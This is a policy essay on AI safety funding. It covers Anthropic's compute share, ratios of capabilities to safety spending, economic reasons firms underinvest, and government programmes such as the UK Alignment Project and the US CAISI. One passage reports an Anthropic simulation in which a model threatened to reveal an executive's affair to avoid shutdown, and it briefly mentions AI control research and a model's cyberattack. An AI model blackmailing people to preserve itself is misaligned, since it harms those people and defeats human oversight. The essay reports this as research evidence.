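The 6% would be higher under a looser rule, because Anthropic counted compute as capabilities work when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) also reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, so a share of compute doesn't fully measure the investment. The figure also covers a single week, which may be unusual, particularly if a large training run started or finished in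 it.

The 6% can still give a rough idea of the money involved. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $17.9 billion at an annual rate. If all of that had gone to research, 6% would be $1.07 billion a year. But much of it pays for running Claude for customers, and the split between the two is unknown. If half went to research, the safety share would be about $540 million a year, and if a quarter did, about $270 million.

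Anthropic therefore probably spends a few hundred million dollars a year on compute for safety research, more than any donor in the table except Coefficient. Its safety staff may cost much less. If each of the 40 people in Stephen McAleese's count cost $600,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $24 million. Compute could still be the larger expense even if Anthropic had several times as many safety staff and paid them more.

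Counts of research spending and shares of compute leave out some of what developers give up for safety. The prospectus also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A delay like that could cost more in lost sales than a year of safety salaries.

Companies' support for outside researchers is easier to track, and so far it has been small. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million. The fund has announced no new grantees in 2026, and Manifund thinks it is winding down. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has promised $5 million for safety research. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised much more to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, but it will give compute rather than cash, with a stated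 value of $250 million over five years.

### Testing the ratios

Public discussion of the gap often relies on a single ratio. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the claim that spending on making AI more powerful exceeds spending on making it safe by 2,000 to 1. A podcast guest has put the ratio at 250 to 1.

A common measure of capabilities funding is companies' capital spending on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. Tom's Hardware put the combined 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, which is about 390 times the $1.85 billion in expected donations.

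A ratio of 2,000 to 1 in 2026 would require safety funding of only about $360 million, roughly what Coefficient committed in August, or capabilities spending of $3.7 trillion. The claim fits 2025 somewhat better, but not well. The same four companies' capital spending was about $410 billion that year, so safety funding would have had to be $205 million, but the donations in the table came to nearly three times that. Funding for alignment research alone might have been as low as $205 million.

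The 250 to 1 ratio is easier to defend. With $725 billion on the capabilities side, it implies about $2.9 billion on the safety side, roughly $1 billion more than the donations in the table. Developers' own safety spending could account for much of that difference, if Anthropic's compute is representative.

Both figures in the 390 to 1 calculation are imperfect, especially the $725 billion for capabilities. It includes equipment that has little to do with AI, data centres that run finished models for customers, and computing power for many companies that don't train frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably used less than half.

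If half of the $725 billion served frontier developers, which is the top of Epoch AI's range, the ratio would fall to about 200 to 1. Some of that money would still pay for answering customers' questions, so counting only research and training would be closer to a comparison of research budgets. Assuming that research and training took half of the developers' compute, the ratio would be about 100 to 1. Neither figure includes researchers' salaries, which would raise the ratio.

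The table shows how much each choice changes the result. The row that adds Anthropic's safety compute uses the estimate of $540 million a year, which assumes that half of the company's compute goes to research.

| Capabilities side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending in 2026, $725 billion | Donations, cautious estimate, $1.3 billion | about 550 to 1 |
| The same $725 billion | Donations in the table, $1.85 billion | about 390 to 1 |
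| Half of it, for frontier developers, $363 billion | $1.85 billion | about 200 to 1 |
| A quarter of it, for their research and training, $181 billion | $1.85 billion | about 100 to 1 |
| The same $181 billion | $1.85 billion plus Anthropic's safety compute, $2.4 billion | about 75 to 1 |
| Other research compute at Anthropic, 94% | Safety research compute at Anthropic, 6% | about 16 to 1 |

If two more developers each spent as much as Anthropic on compute for safety, the ratio in the fifth row would fall to about 50 to 1. Only the last row compares the same resource, measured the same way, on both sides. Its ratio is also close to the lower end of the staff ratios inside the leading companies. But it describes one company that presents itself as unusually committed to safety, so other developers may well devote a smaller share to it.

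Adding Anthropic's compute bill to the $725 billion would count some of the same spending twice, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies such as Amazon and Google, whose capital spending already includes the chips and buildings. Capital spending also counts the full price of equipment in the year a company buys it, even though the equipment will be used for years. This makes the capabilities side look larger while companies are building quickly.

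Comparing the totals over time, using the same method each year, avoids some of these problems. Capital spending by the four companies was about 720 times the donations in Manifund's table in 2025, and on current plans it will be about 390 times the donations in 2026. The ratio is falling because donations are set to triple while capital spending rises by 77%. The difference in dollars is still growing, from about $410 billion to more than $720 billion.

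## Why developers may spend too little on safety

Safety spending is too low if another dollar of safety research would be worth more than a dollar to society. A ratio of several hundred to one between capabilities and safety spending does not show this. If the first billion dollars a year of safety research prevented $20 billion of expected harm and the tenth billion prevented only $500 million, society should stop adding money somewhere between the two, however much companies spend on capabilities.

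Nobody has measured that return for AI safety research, but Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, reviewed some theoretical estimates in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). In one, the economist Charles Jones modeled how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI ends humanity. Even with no weight on future generations, some versions of his model justify spending 1% of GDP a year, and his baseline version justifies more than 8%. For the United States, 1% would be about $300 billion, more than 150 times the AI safety donations expected for 2026. But Jones had to assume how likely the catastrophe is and how much spending can reduce that likelihood.

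A company decides how much to spend on safety by comparing the cost with the benefit to itself. Economists have four reasons to expect it to spend less than would be best for society: much of the harm from AI falls on other people, rivals can copy safety findings, a company can lose no more than it is worth, and whoever slows down first loses ground to competitors. The reasoning is mostly theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by experts from many countries, noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

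### Harm to people outside the company

Harm from AI is an externality when it falls on people who had no say in the decisions behind it. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a real person without consent, the developer may earn a fee and the user gets the images, while the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this example and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is thinly spread, delayed or hard to trace. In an abstract posted on TaxProf Blog (*Eyal & Arbel*), the law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel write that the rewards of powerful models "are private" while "the harms are socialized".

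Reputation and regulation can make the company bear some of these costs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the example of self-driving cars in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. The two believe that safety helped decide which companies succeeded, though their sample is small. Regulators controlled Cruise's licence, so the example is at least as much evidence for the effect of regulation as for that of reputation.

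Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample in social media, where companies have arguably neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what people see, and neither customers nor regulators have done much to stop them. When a car hits a pedestrian, the public knows which company built the car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Some AI harms will be as easy to trace to one developer as a car accident, but others, such as a gradual rise in fraud, will be much harder.

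Even when a harm can be traced, companies may not learn from it in time. Cruise's failures were small enough for regulators to act and for other companies to learn from them. The largest accidents that AI safety researchers worry about might leave no opportunity to correct the mistakes that caused them.

### Findings that rivals can copy

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and no one can easily be excluded from it. Many safety findings come close to meeting this definition. Once the 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback was published, any developer could use the method without having paid for the research. Friedman (2025) similarly argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that when software for detecting and limiting dangerous behaviour in AI systems becomes public, rivals may be able to copy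 or reverse-engineer it.

Suppose a new safety method costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $30 million in expected accident costs. Together they would save $150 million, so the research is worth doing. But no developer will pay for it alone, because it would spend $100 million to save $30 million and would do better to wait for another company's results. If the five split the bill, each would pay $20 million and gain $10 million overall.

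*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, argues that developers have a reason to free-ride on one another's work in collecting data that makes models safer. It adds that how much they free-ride depends on how safety affects what customers buy.

A company could keep a safety method secret to stop competitors from copying it. That would make the research more profitable, but society would lose much of the benefit because other developers' models would be no safer.

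In practice, developers publish a good deal of safety research. Publishing helps them recruit researchers and improves their reputation, and many of their staff care about the risks. A company may also want its rivals to be safer, since a serious accident at one developer could bring strict rules for all of them. The copying problem is therefore weaker than in the example of the five developers. But companies decide whether to publish after they have decided what to fund, so their willingness to share findings is poor evidence that they fund enough research. Several leading developers have also voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but this too is poor evidence of enough funding. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well these measures work over the long term.

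### Losses larger than the company

Once the damage a company causes is enough to bankrupt it, any further damage costs its owners nothing. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, analyzes a case that the policy analyst Dean Ball raised, in which an AI company worth $800 billion causes a $5 trillion accident. Baker assumes that a $400 billion loss would bankrupt the company, because much of its value is goodwill, which would vanish in a crisis.

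Now suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of this accident by one percentage point, for example from 3% to 2%. The value of the measure is the reduction in risk multiplied by the loss it prevents:

Value to society: 0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

Value to the company: 0.01 × $400 billion = $4 billion

The company would pay $3 billion for the measure but not $10 billion, even though society would be $40 billion better off at the higher price.

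The gap depends on the size of the accident. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The table shows the same one-point reduction for accidents that large, assuming that courts would make the company pay for as much of the damage as it could afford.

| Damage | Most the company can lose | Value to society | Value to the company |
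|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | $125 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| $5 trillion | $400 billion | $50 billion | $4 billion |
| $16 trillion | $400 billion | $160 billion | $4 billion |

The bankruptcy argument applies only to disasters that cost more than the company can pay, so it gives this company no reason to underspend on preventing an accident as costly as Katrina. AI developers are also becoming more valuable, so they could pay for larger disasters. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations. But even a company that could lose $2 trillion before going bankrupt would value the measure against the $5 trillion accident at $20 billion, less than half its value to society.

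A company that values preventing an accident at about one-twelfth of its value to society may still spend more than one-twelfth of what it should, because the first precautions usually remove the most risk. Baker gives the example of an accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so that preventing it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. His figures fit a rule under which every $20 million of safety spending makes the accident ten times less likely. The company would stop after spending $13.3 million, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. The company would therefore spend more than a third of the ideal amount, but the remaining risk would still have an expected cost to society of more than $100 million.

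### The cost of slowing down first

Safety work can also make a developer less competitive. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and compute used for safety research is not available for building the next model. Friedman describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer might prefer that all of them slow down but none wants to do so alone. He quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he decided that others would build them anyway. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that OpenAI also warns in its charter of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

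Gan (2026) models this argument mathematically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three developers each choose how much of their compute to use for capabilities research. The first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field is more likely to win a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

Delay gives safety researchers time to learn more, which usually lowers the hazard, a measure of catastrophe risk that adds up over time. Waiting also means earning money later, at a cost of 0.25% a month. If a common rule bound all three companies, they would therefore accept another month of delay as long as it cut the total hazard by at least 0.25%. A company acting alone demands a much larger reduction:

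N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies and r is the monthly loss from waiting. N × r is 0.75% rather than 0.25% because each of the three companies counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. The other term is the value of winning. It depends on κ, which is how much a month's lead improves a company's odds, and π, which is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets κ at 0.075 and π at one half. This term adds 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure under a common rule. In the model, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under the common rule.

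These results are illustrations. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ to make the companies in the model race at the speed he had assumed. The model shows how competition could produce a dangerous race, but it can't show that competition explains how fast companies develop AI today.

The model also gives a rough estimate of what safety research costs a company in a race. A company that permanently moves one percentage point of its compute out of capabilities research finishes about three days later, which lowers its chance of winning by roughly 0.2 percentage points. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, that lower chance would cost the company about $1.8 billion. The compute itself would cost about $270 million over 18 months at the rate Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. On these assumptions, most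 of the cost of safety research comes from the lower chance of winning.

Extra safety work may also achieve less when companies are racing. In his main results, Gan fixes each company's safety share at 5% of compute. When he raises it to 25% for every company, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. The companies respond by putting more compute into capabilities, which cancels part of the gain. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance is about 4%.

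Developers sometimes slow down on their own despite competition, as Anthropic did when it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. But the pressure to move quickly is strong. According to Mills, Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over the next five years, and developers will have to earn a profit on that investment.

### When safety pays for itself

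Some safety work needs no outside support because customers want it. The contractors who tested InstructGPT preferred it to a much larger model that was worse at following instructions, and businesses have good reasons to avoid a chatbot that insults people or invents facts.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can pay for extra safety training, which lowers its costs and helps it win business from the others. Competition therefore leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

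This seems to contradict the *International AI Safety Report*, which says that companies in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs and strong network effects tend to invest too little in safety. The conclusions differ mainly because Tsoy assumes that the businesses selling to the public bear the cost of the chatbot's mistakes, so competition gives them a reason to prevent those mistakes. They lose that reason when strangers bear the cost instead.

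In Tsoy's model, the developer may still spend too little on safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but the developer has to recover the cost by bargaining over fees. Suppose a safer AI system would save three agencies $1 million each, and the developer can obtain half of that in higher fees. A $2 million safety project would be worth doing, but the developer would lose money because it would get back only $1.5 million.

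Customers also have to be able to recognise a safer product. In the abstract of a talk, *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems*, the philosopher Amanda Askell argues that markets, liability law and regulation are the standard incentives for making products safe. Where these are too weak, for instance because buyers know much less than sellers, competition could push safety below the level that is best for society. A customer soon notices that a chatbot makes things up, but can't easily tell whether a model would help someone design a pathogen, and may have no reason to pay more for one that wouldn't. Tsoy's results support the view that safety pays for itself, but only for everyday failures, because his model leaves out catastrophic risks.

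### If AI is a normal technology

The $5 trillion example assumes that AI could cause an accident of that size. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology that will spread gradually through the economy and that people can control with familiar methods. Catastrophic misalignment would occur if an advanced system caused disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions. They call this risk speculative because its true probability may be zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already fixed, and better measurements later settled whether it would hit.

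They are doubtful mainly because organisations test new systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws because its owner had told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would never be trusted to run a factory. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct. They also think the main defences against misuse belong outside the models, in places such as email filters and controls on dangerous biological materials.

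If they are right that the chance is zero, no safety measure can reduce it, and the measure is worth nothing rather than $50 billion. But uncertainty about the danger does not change the ratio between the measure's value to society and its value to the company. If there is a one in ten chance that the danger is real, the measure is worth $5 billion to society and $400 million to the company, still more than twelve to one. Spending $1 billion on it would then be worthwhile for society but not for the company. If the chance is one in a thousand, the measure is worth only $50 million to society, and nobody should pay $1 billion for it.

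Experts' estimates are a weak guide to that probability. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such numbers are personal judgements, since there are no comparable past events to base them on. In a simulation by Anthropic that Leigh describes, a model working as a company's email assistant learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal his affair. Most other leading models also chose blackmail most of the time. The result shows that a model can behave harmfully without being told to, but a staged test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, or whether developers would catch it first.

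*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is a fair criticism of the reasoning, but it does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

The two sides disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about whether to fund research. Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for research on AI risks, especially neglected questions such as how criminals and other attackers use AI. They also accept that companies in many industries have neglected safety when the harm fell on other people. Research that could show whether a speculative risk is real may be valuable even to people who expect reassuring results.

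### Research without a paying customer

The economic argument is weakest for work that improves a product in ways buyers notice, such as reducing invented facts or offensive answers. It is also fairly weak for preventing model theft, because the developer would lose a valuable asset, although a thief could also harm other people.

The case that developers spend too little is much stronger for exploratory research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such work is probably undersupplied because the costs come at the start and many of the benefits go to others. One example is finding ways to supervise systems whose answers people can't judge. The work may take years and fail, rivals could adopt a successful method cheaply, and much of the benefit could lie in preventing disasters too large for any company to pay for. Interpretability research is a more mixed case because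 it may help prevent the same disasters, but companies such as Goodfire have also found ways to sell it.

Even for exploratory research, the argument shows only that developers left to themselves would probably spend too little. Donors and governments also pay for this work, so total funding could be adequate even if company spending is not. That depends partly on whether outside money goes to projects that companies would have paid for anyway.

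Some of the most neglected work may have little to do with training models. A developer gains almost nothing from studying how fraudsters use a competitor's chatbot, or from helping laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA. This work could prevent harm whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or something far more dangerous, but most of the people it protects are not the developer's customers.

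## Public funding of alignment research

The main argument for publicly funding exploratory alignment research is that much of it benefits many people but gives companies too little to sell. Governments already pay for astronomy and pure mathematics, which are similar in this way.

Public money can also make researchers more independent. Staff at a developer may find it hard to publish results that embarrass their employer, and many philanthropic grants come from technology fortunes. But independent researchers need computing power as well as salaries. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants a permanent National AI Research Resource, which would give academics and students shared access to it. Without the resource, he warned, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced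 by House Science* (2026). A House committee approved his bill by 29 votes to 0.

Some advocates add that spending early lowers later costs, and compare alignment with clean energy. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30. Public research and subsidies supported the industry while panels were too expensive for most buyers, and manufacturers found cheaper methods as they produced more. If the price falls by 20% each time total production doubles, ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. Advocates hope that alignment methods that now make a model slower or more expensive will improve in the same way until companies adopt them for commercial reasons, as has already happened with RLHF.

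The comparison with solar power has two weaknesses. Engineers could measure solar power's progress in dollars per watt, but alignment has no such unit, so a government can't easily tell whether its funding is producing results. An alignment method may also fail on a more capable model that is better at evading oversight, whereas a solar panel keeps working when demand grows.

The clean-energy and public-good arguments also support funding different kinds of research. Solar power needed subsidies until private buyers took over, whereas research that never leads to a product needs public money for as long as it continues. A government that took solar power as its model might favour alignment work that is close to becoming a product, which is the work companies have the most reason to fund themselves.

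### Spending while regulation is blocked

Philip Fox, who works on AI policy at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, argued in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025) that few voters were paying attention to AI, so politicians had little to gain from imposing costly safety rules. He also argued that companies were becoming harder to regulate as the economy and the armed forces came to depend on them. He expected an accident, a wave of job losses or some less predictable event to get the public's attention within one to three years.

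Until then, Fox wanted governments to spend much more on alignment research. Politicians of all parties want to prevent cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, and research spending imposes no rules on anyone. Countries without frontier developers could contribute in return for access to models. He thought the money would be useful even if the research failed, because governments would learn that alignment might be impossible and could plan for that.

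Fox asks governments to pay, at least at first, through a Global Alignment Fund. He considers 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes, including the United States, the UK, Germany, India and Japan. Each would add 1% of what its government spends on research and development (R&D). Their combined GDP is about $60 trillion, and he assumes that governments provide about a fifth of all R&D spending. If R&D averages 3% of GDP across the group, the fund would receive:

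$60 trillion × 3% × 20% × 1% = $3.6 billion a year

Fox calls the result an almost tenfold increase because he estimates that the world spends at most $400 million a year on alignment. To get that figure, he added $100 million for government institutes to Stephen McAleese's estimate of $176 million for everyone else, then allowed a generous margin for error.

The starting point is now much higher. Another $3.6 billion would roughly triple what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026, although not all of their giving is for alignment.

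Voters have also started to pay attention to AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll at the November midterms said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. These events support Fox's forecast of a wake-up moment, but they weaken his case for spending as a substitute for regulation, because public concern could make regulation easier to pass. Research would still be necessary in that case, because a law can't usefully require developers to test for deception until someone has a test that works.

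### The United Kingdom

According to Mint, UK AISI is the best-funded government agency for testing advanced AI models, with a budget of about £66 million ($88 million) a year. The British government gave it £240 million in 2025, presumably to last several years. The budget covers tests of new models as well as research, so only part of it pays for alignment work.

The institute's main programme for outside researchers, the Alignment Project, opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's biggest donor, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The new fund was larger than that amount, though the $12 million reflects a narrow definition of the field.

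The official call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, sought research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to (AI control), and on how to design systems that don't try in the first place. Universities, non-profits and companies could apply, and researchers who had never considered the subject were welcome.

Applicants had six weeks to submit a first proposal. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor from UK AISI, before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final versions. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Of these, 101 reached the shortlist and 60 won grants, a success rate of about 7%.

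By then the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase, and Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several philanthropic funders also joined. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had been partners since the launch. British taxpayers therefore paid for only part of the fund. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, and the fund could also offer computing power.

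Three of the projects show how broad the programme is:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. They are also examining whether designers could influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.
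- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results researchers may find easier to predict, and possibly to steer.

When UK AISI announced the grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. On the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, it now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The change matters most to people new to the field. An economist can spend a year on alignment with one grant, but may hesitate to train doctoral students in it without knowing whether there will be another.

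Britain also funds alignment through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which supports high-risk research. Transformer reports that ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. The programme aims to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely.

### The United States

The American institute, CAISI, received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, about a ninth of UK AISI's budget. It received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The money is part of at least $55 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where CAISI is based. The instructions that accompanied the spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, allow CAISI "up to" $10 million,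 so the full amount is not guaranteed.

Politicians from both parties want to increase it, but their figures differ widely.

| Proposal | Money for CAISI each year | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 spending law | up to $10 million | in force |
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | through committee in June 2026 |
| President's budget request | $27 million, 2027 | request to Congress |
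| Great American AI Act | $100 million, 2027 to 2029 | discussion draft |

Two of these proposals would only authorise the money. An authorisation lets Congress spend up to a certain sum, but a separate appropriations law has to provide the money each year and can provide less. Even if Obernolte's bill passed, CAISI could still receive only $10 million.

Obernolte considers his own bill's $20 million too low. In committee, he proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. The $100 million figure also appears in the draft Great American AI Act, which he released in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would set up a programme in which public and private laboratories evaluate AI systems together.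 The draft would also stop states from passing their own laws on how companies develop frontier models, which makes it much more contentious than a funding bill.

A joint bill has since become less certain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, and may proceed without him. The changes that Lau and colleagues describe concern state laws, safety incident reports and audits rather than research funding.

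The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The plan did not set a budget for the programme. The NSF had already started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, a $20 million programme of university grants partly funded by Open Philanthropy.

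The president's 2027 budget would give CAISI about $16 million more but cut the NSF's budget by $4.8 billion, to $4.0 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The NSF is the largest federal funder of university research in computer science. If even half a percent of the cut fell on alignment and closely related research, universities would lose more than CAISI gained.

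Congress seems unlikely to accept that cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $8.8 billion for the NSF, about the same as in 2026, and $1.1 billion for NIST. Its summary gives no figure for CAISI. The proposals are not yet law, and the government is running on a temporary measure that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Temporary measures usually keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level, so CAISI is probably still operating on about $10 million a year.

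All these sums are small beside what governments spend on AI for other purposes. That total is hard to calculate because the money is spread across defence, universities and computing facilities. For 2027, however, the administration has requested $46 billion in its defence budget for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. This is about 1,700 times its request for CAISI. The comparison overstates the difference in annual spending because data centres last for years, and Congress has not approved the $46 billion, but even a tenth of that sum would be 170 times CAISI's request.

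### Canada, the European Union and China

In its 2024 budget, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, which shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American centre. Its budget of C$10 million a year is smaller than the American centre's. The Canadian institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research both support the Alignment Project, so some Canadian money reaches alignment researchers through the British fund.

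The European AI Office, the European Union's most visible public body in this area, is mainly a regulator, not an alignment research programme. Academics can apply to the EU's general science funders, but they compete there with researchers in every other subject.

In China, safety research depends largely on state funding. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, traces this to two laws from 2016. The Charity Law requires charities to work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and in practice donors favour approved causes such as education and health. A law on overseas organisations requires foreign non-profits to register with the authorities or work through an approved Chinese partner. In the following years, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80 to 90% of their money from abroad to getting the same share from domestic sources.

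A few of China's 539 billionaires could afford to build an independent field of safety research, but none has done so. Most Chinese safety work takes place in large state-backed institutions that have other priorities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier safety, but it also develops its own language models. China's counterpart to the British and American institutes is a network of people who already work elsewhere, and it has no separate budget.

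According to ChinaTalk, this limits which ideas researchers can explore. In the United States or Europe, a young researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on a question that neither the government nor a frontier developer considers important. State institutions are more hierarchical and less likely to support someone with few credentials and an unpopular idea. China's experience is therefore an argument for combining public money with private donations instead of relying on the state alone.

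### Whether the field can use more money

More money achieves little if there are too few good projects to spend it on. The Alignment Project's first round offers some evidence that more good projects were available. At the average grant of £450,000, funding the 41 shortlisted projects it rejected would have cost another £18 million. Some probably deserved rejection, since reviewers turned them down after reading their full plans. But the shortlist had already excluded about seven in eight applications, so the field could probably have used at least several million pounds more right away.

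A fund on Fox's scale would be much harder to spend. At about $600,000 per grant, $3.6 billion a year would pay for 6,000 projects, more than seven times the number that applied to the Alignment Project. Funding every applicant at that rate would have cost only about $480 million. Large experiments and compute could use some of the rest, but a government that tried to spend billions in the first year would have to accept many weak proposals.

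A longer programme could increase the supply of alignment researchers. Permanent university posts would let established scientists move into the field and train students, as public funding has done for mathematics. This would take several years, which is an argument for starting early and raising the budget in steps.

Government institutes also have trouble hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that experts in testing AI can easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". UK AISI has still managed to hire more than 100 technical staff, including some senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but keeping them may be harder. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, now leads Resolution, whose grant from Coefficient Giving is nearly twice UK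 AISI's annual budget.

### A rush of relabelled work

Large budgets could also lead researchers to describe ordinary AI work as alignment. The two can be hard to tell apart, even in one of the Alignment Project's own grants. The Stanford team wants to make the results of training more predictable, which would help with safety. It will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which would help any developer. The grant may be a good one, but a less careful funder could support many projects whose only clear result was faster training or better performance.

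Some alignment researchers would rather have no government money at all, because they worry it would fill the field with weak work. They argue that the average researcher in a field, rather than the best, determines which work wins praise and jobs. If a government suddenly offered $100 billion, newcomers with weak projects might soon outnumber everyone else, review one another's proposals and teach the next generation their standards. Cancer research can survive a lot of poor work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help patients, but alignment has no equivalent trial for systems that don't exist yet.

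The argument is stronger against a sudden, large increase in funding than against public funding in general. Machine learning is also a huge field with much public funding, and it has progressed rapidly. It has clear tests of success, but so do parts of alignment. Reviewers can check whether a method stops current models from deceiving users in a standard set of tests. Theoretical work is harder to judge, because a proof may be correct but irrelevant to how real AI systems behave.

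Private funders also have to recognise good research without a reliable test. Governments can limit the damage by increasing budgets gradually, paying for independent attempts to repeat important results, and asking applicants what their work would contribute to safety if it also made models more capable. These measures would not remove the incentive to relabel capabilities work as safety research, but grants of a few hundred thousand pounds, awarded after two rounds of review, are less vulnerable to it than a general subsidy.

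### Who directs the research

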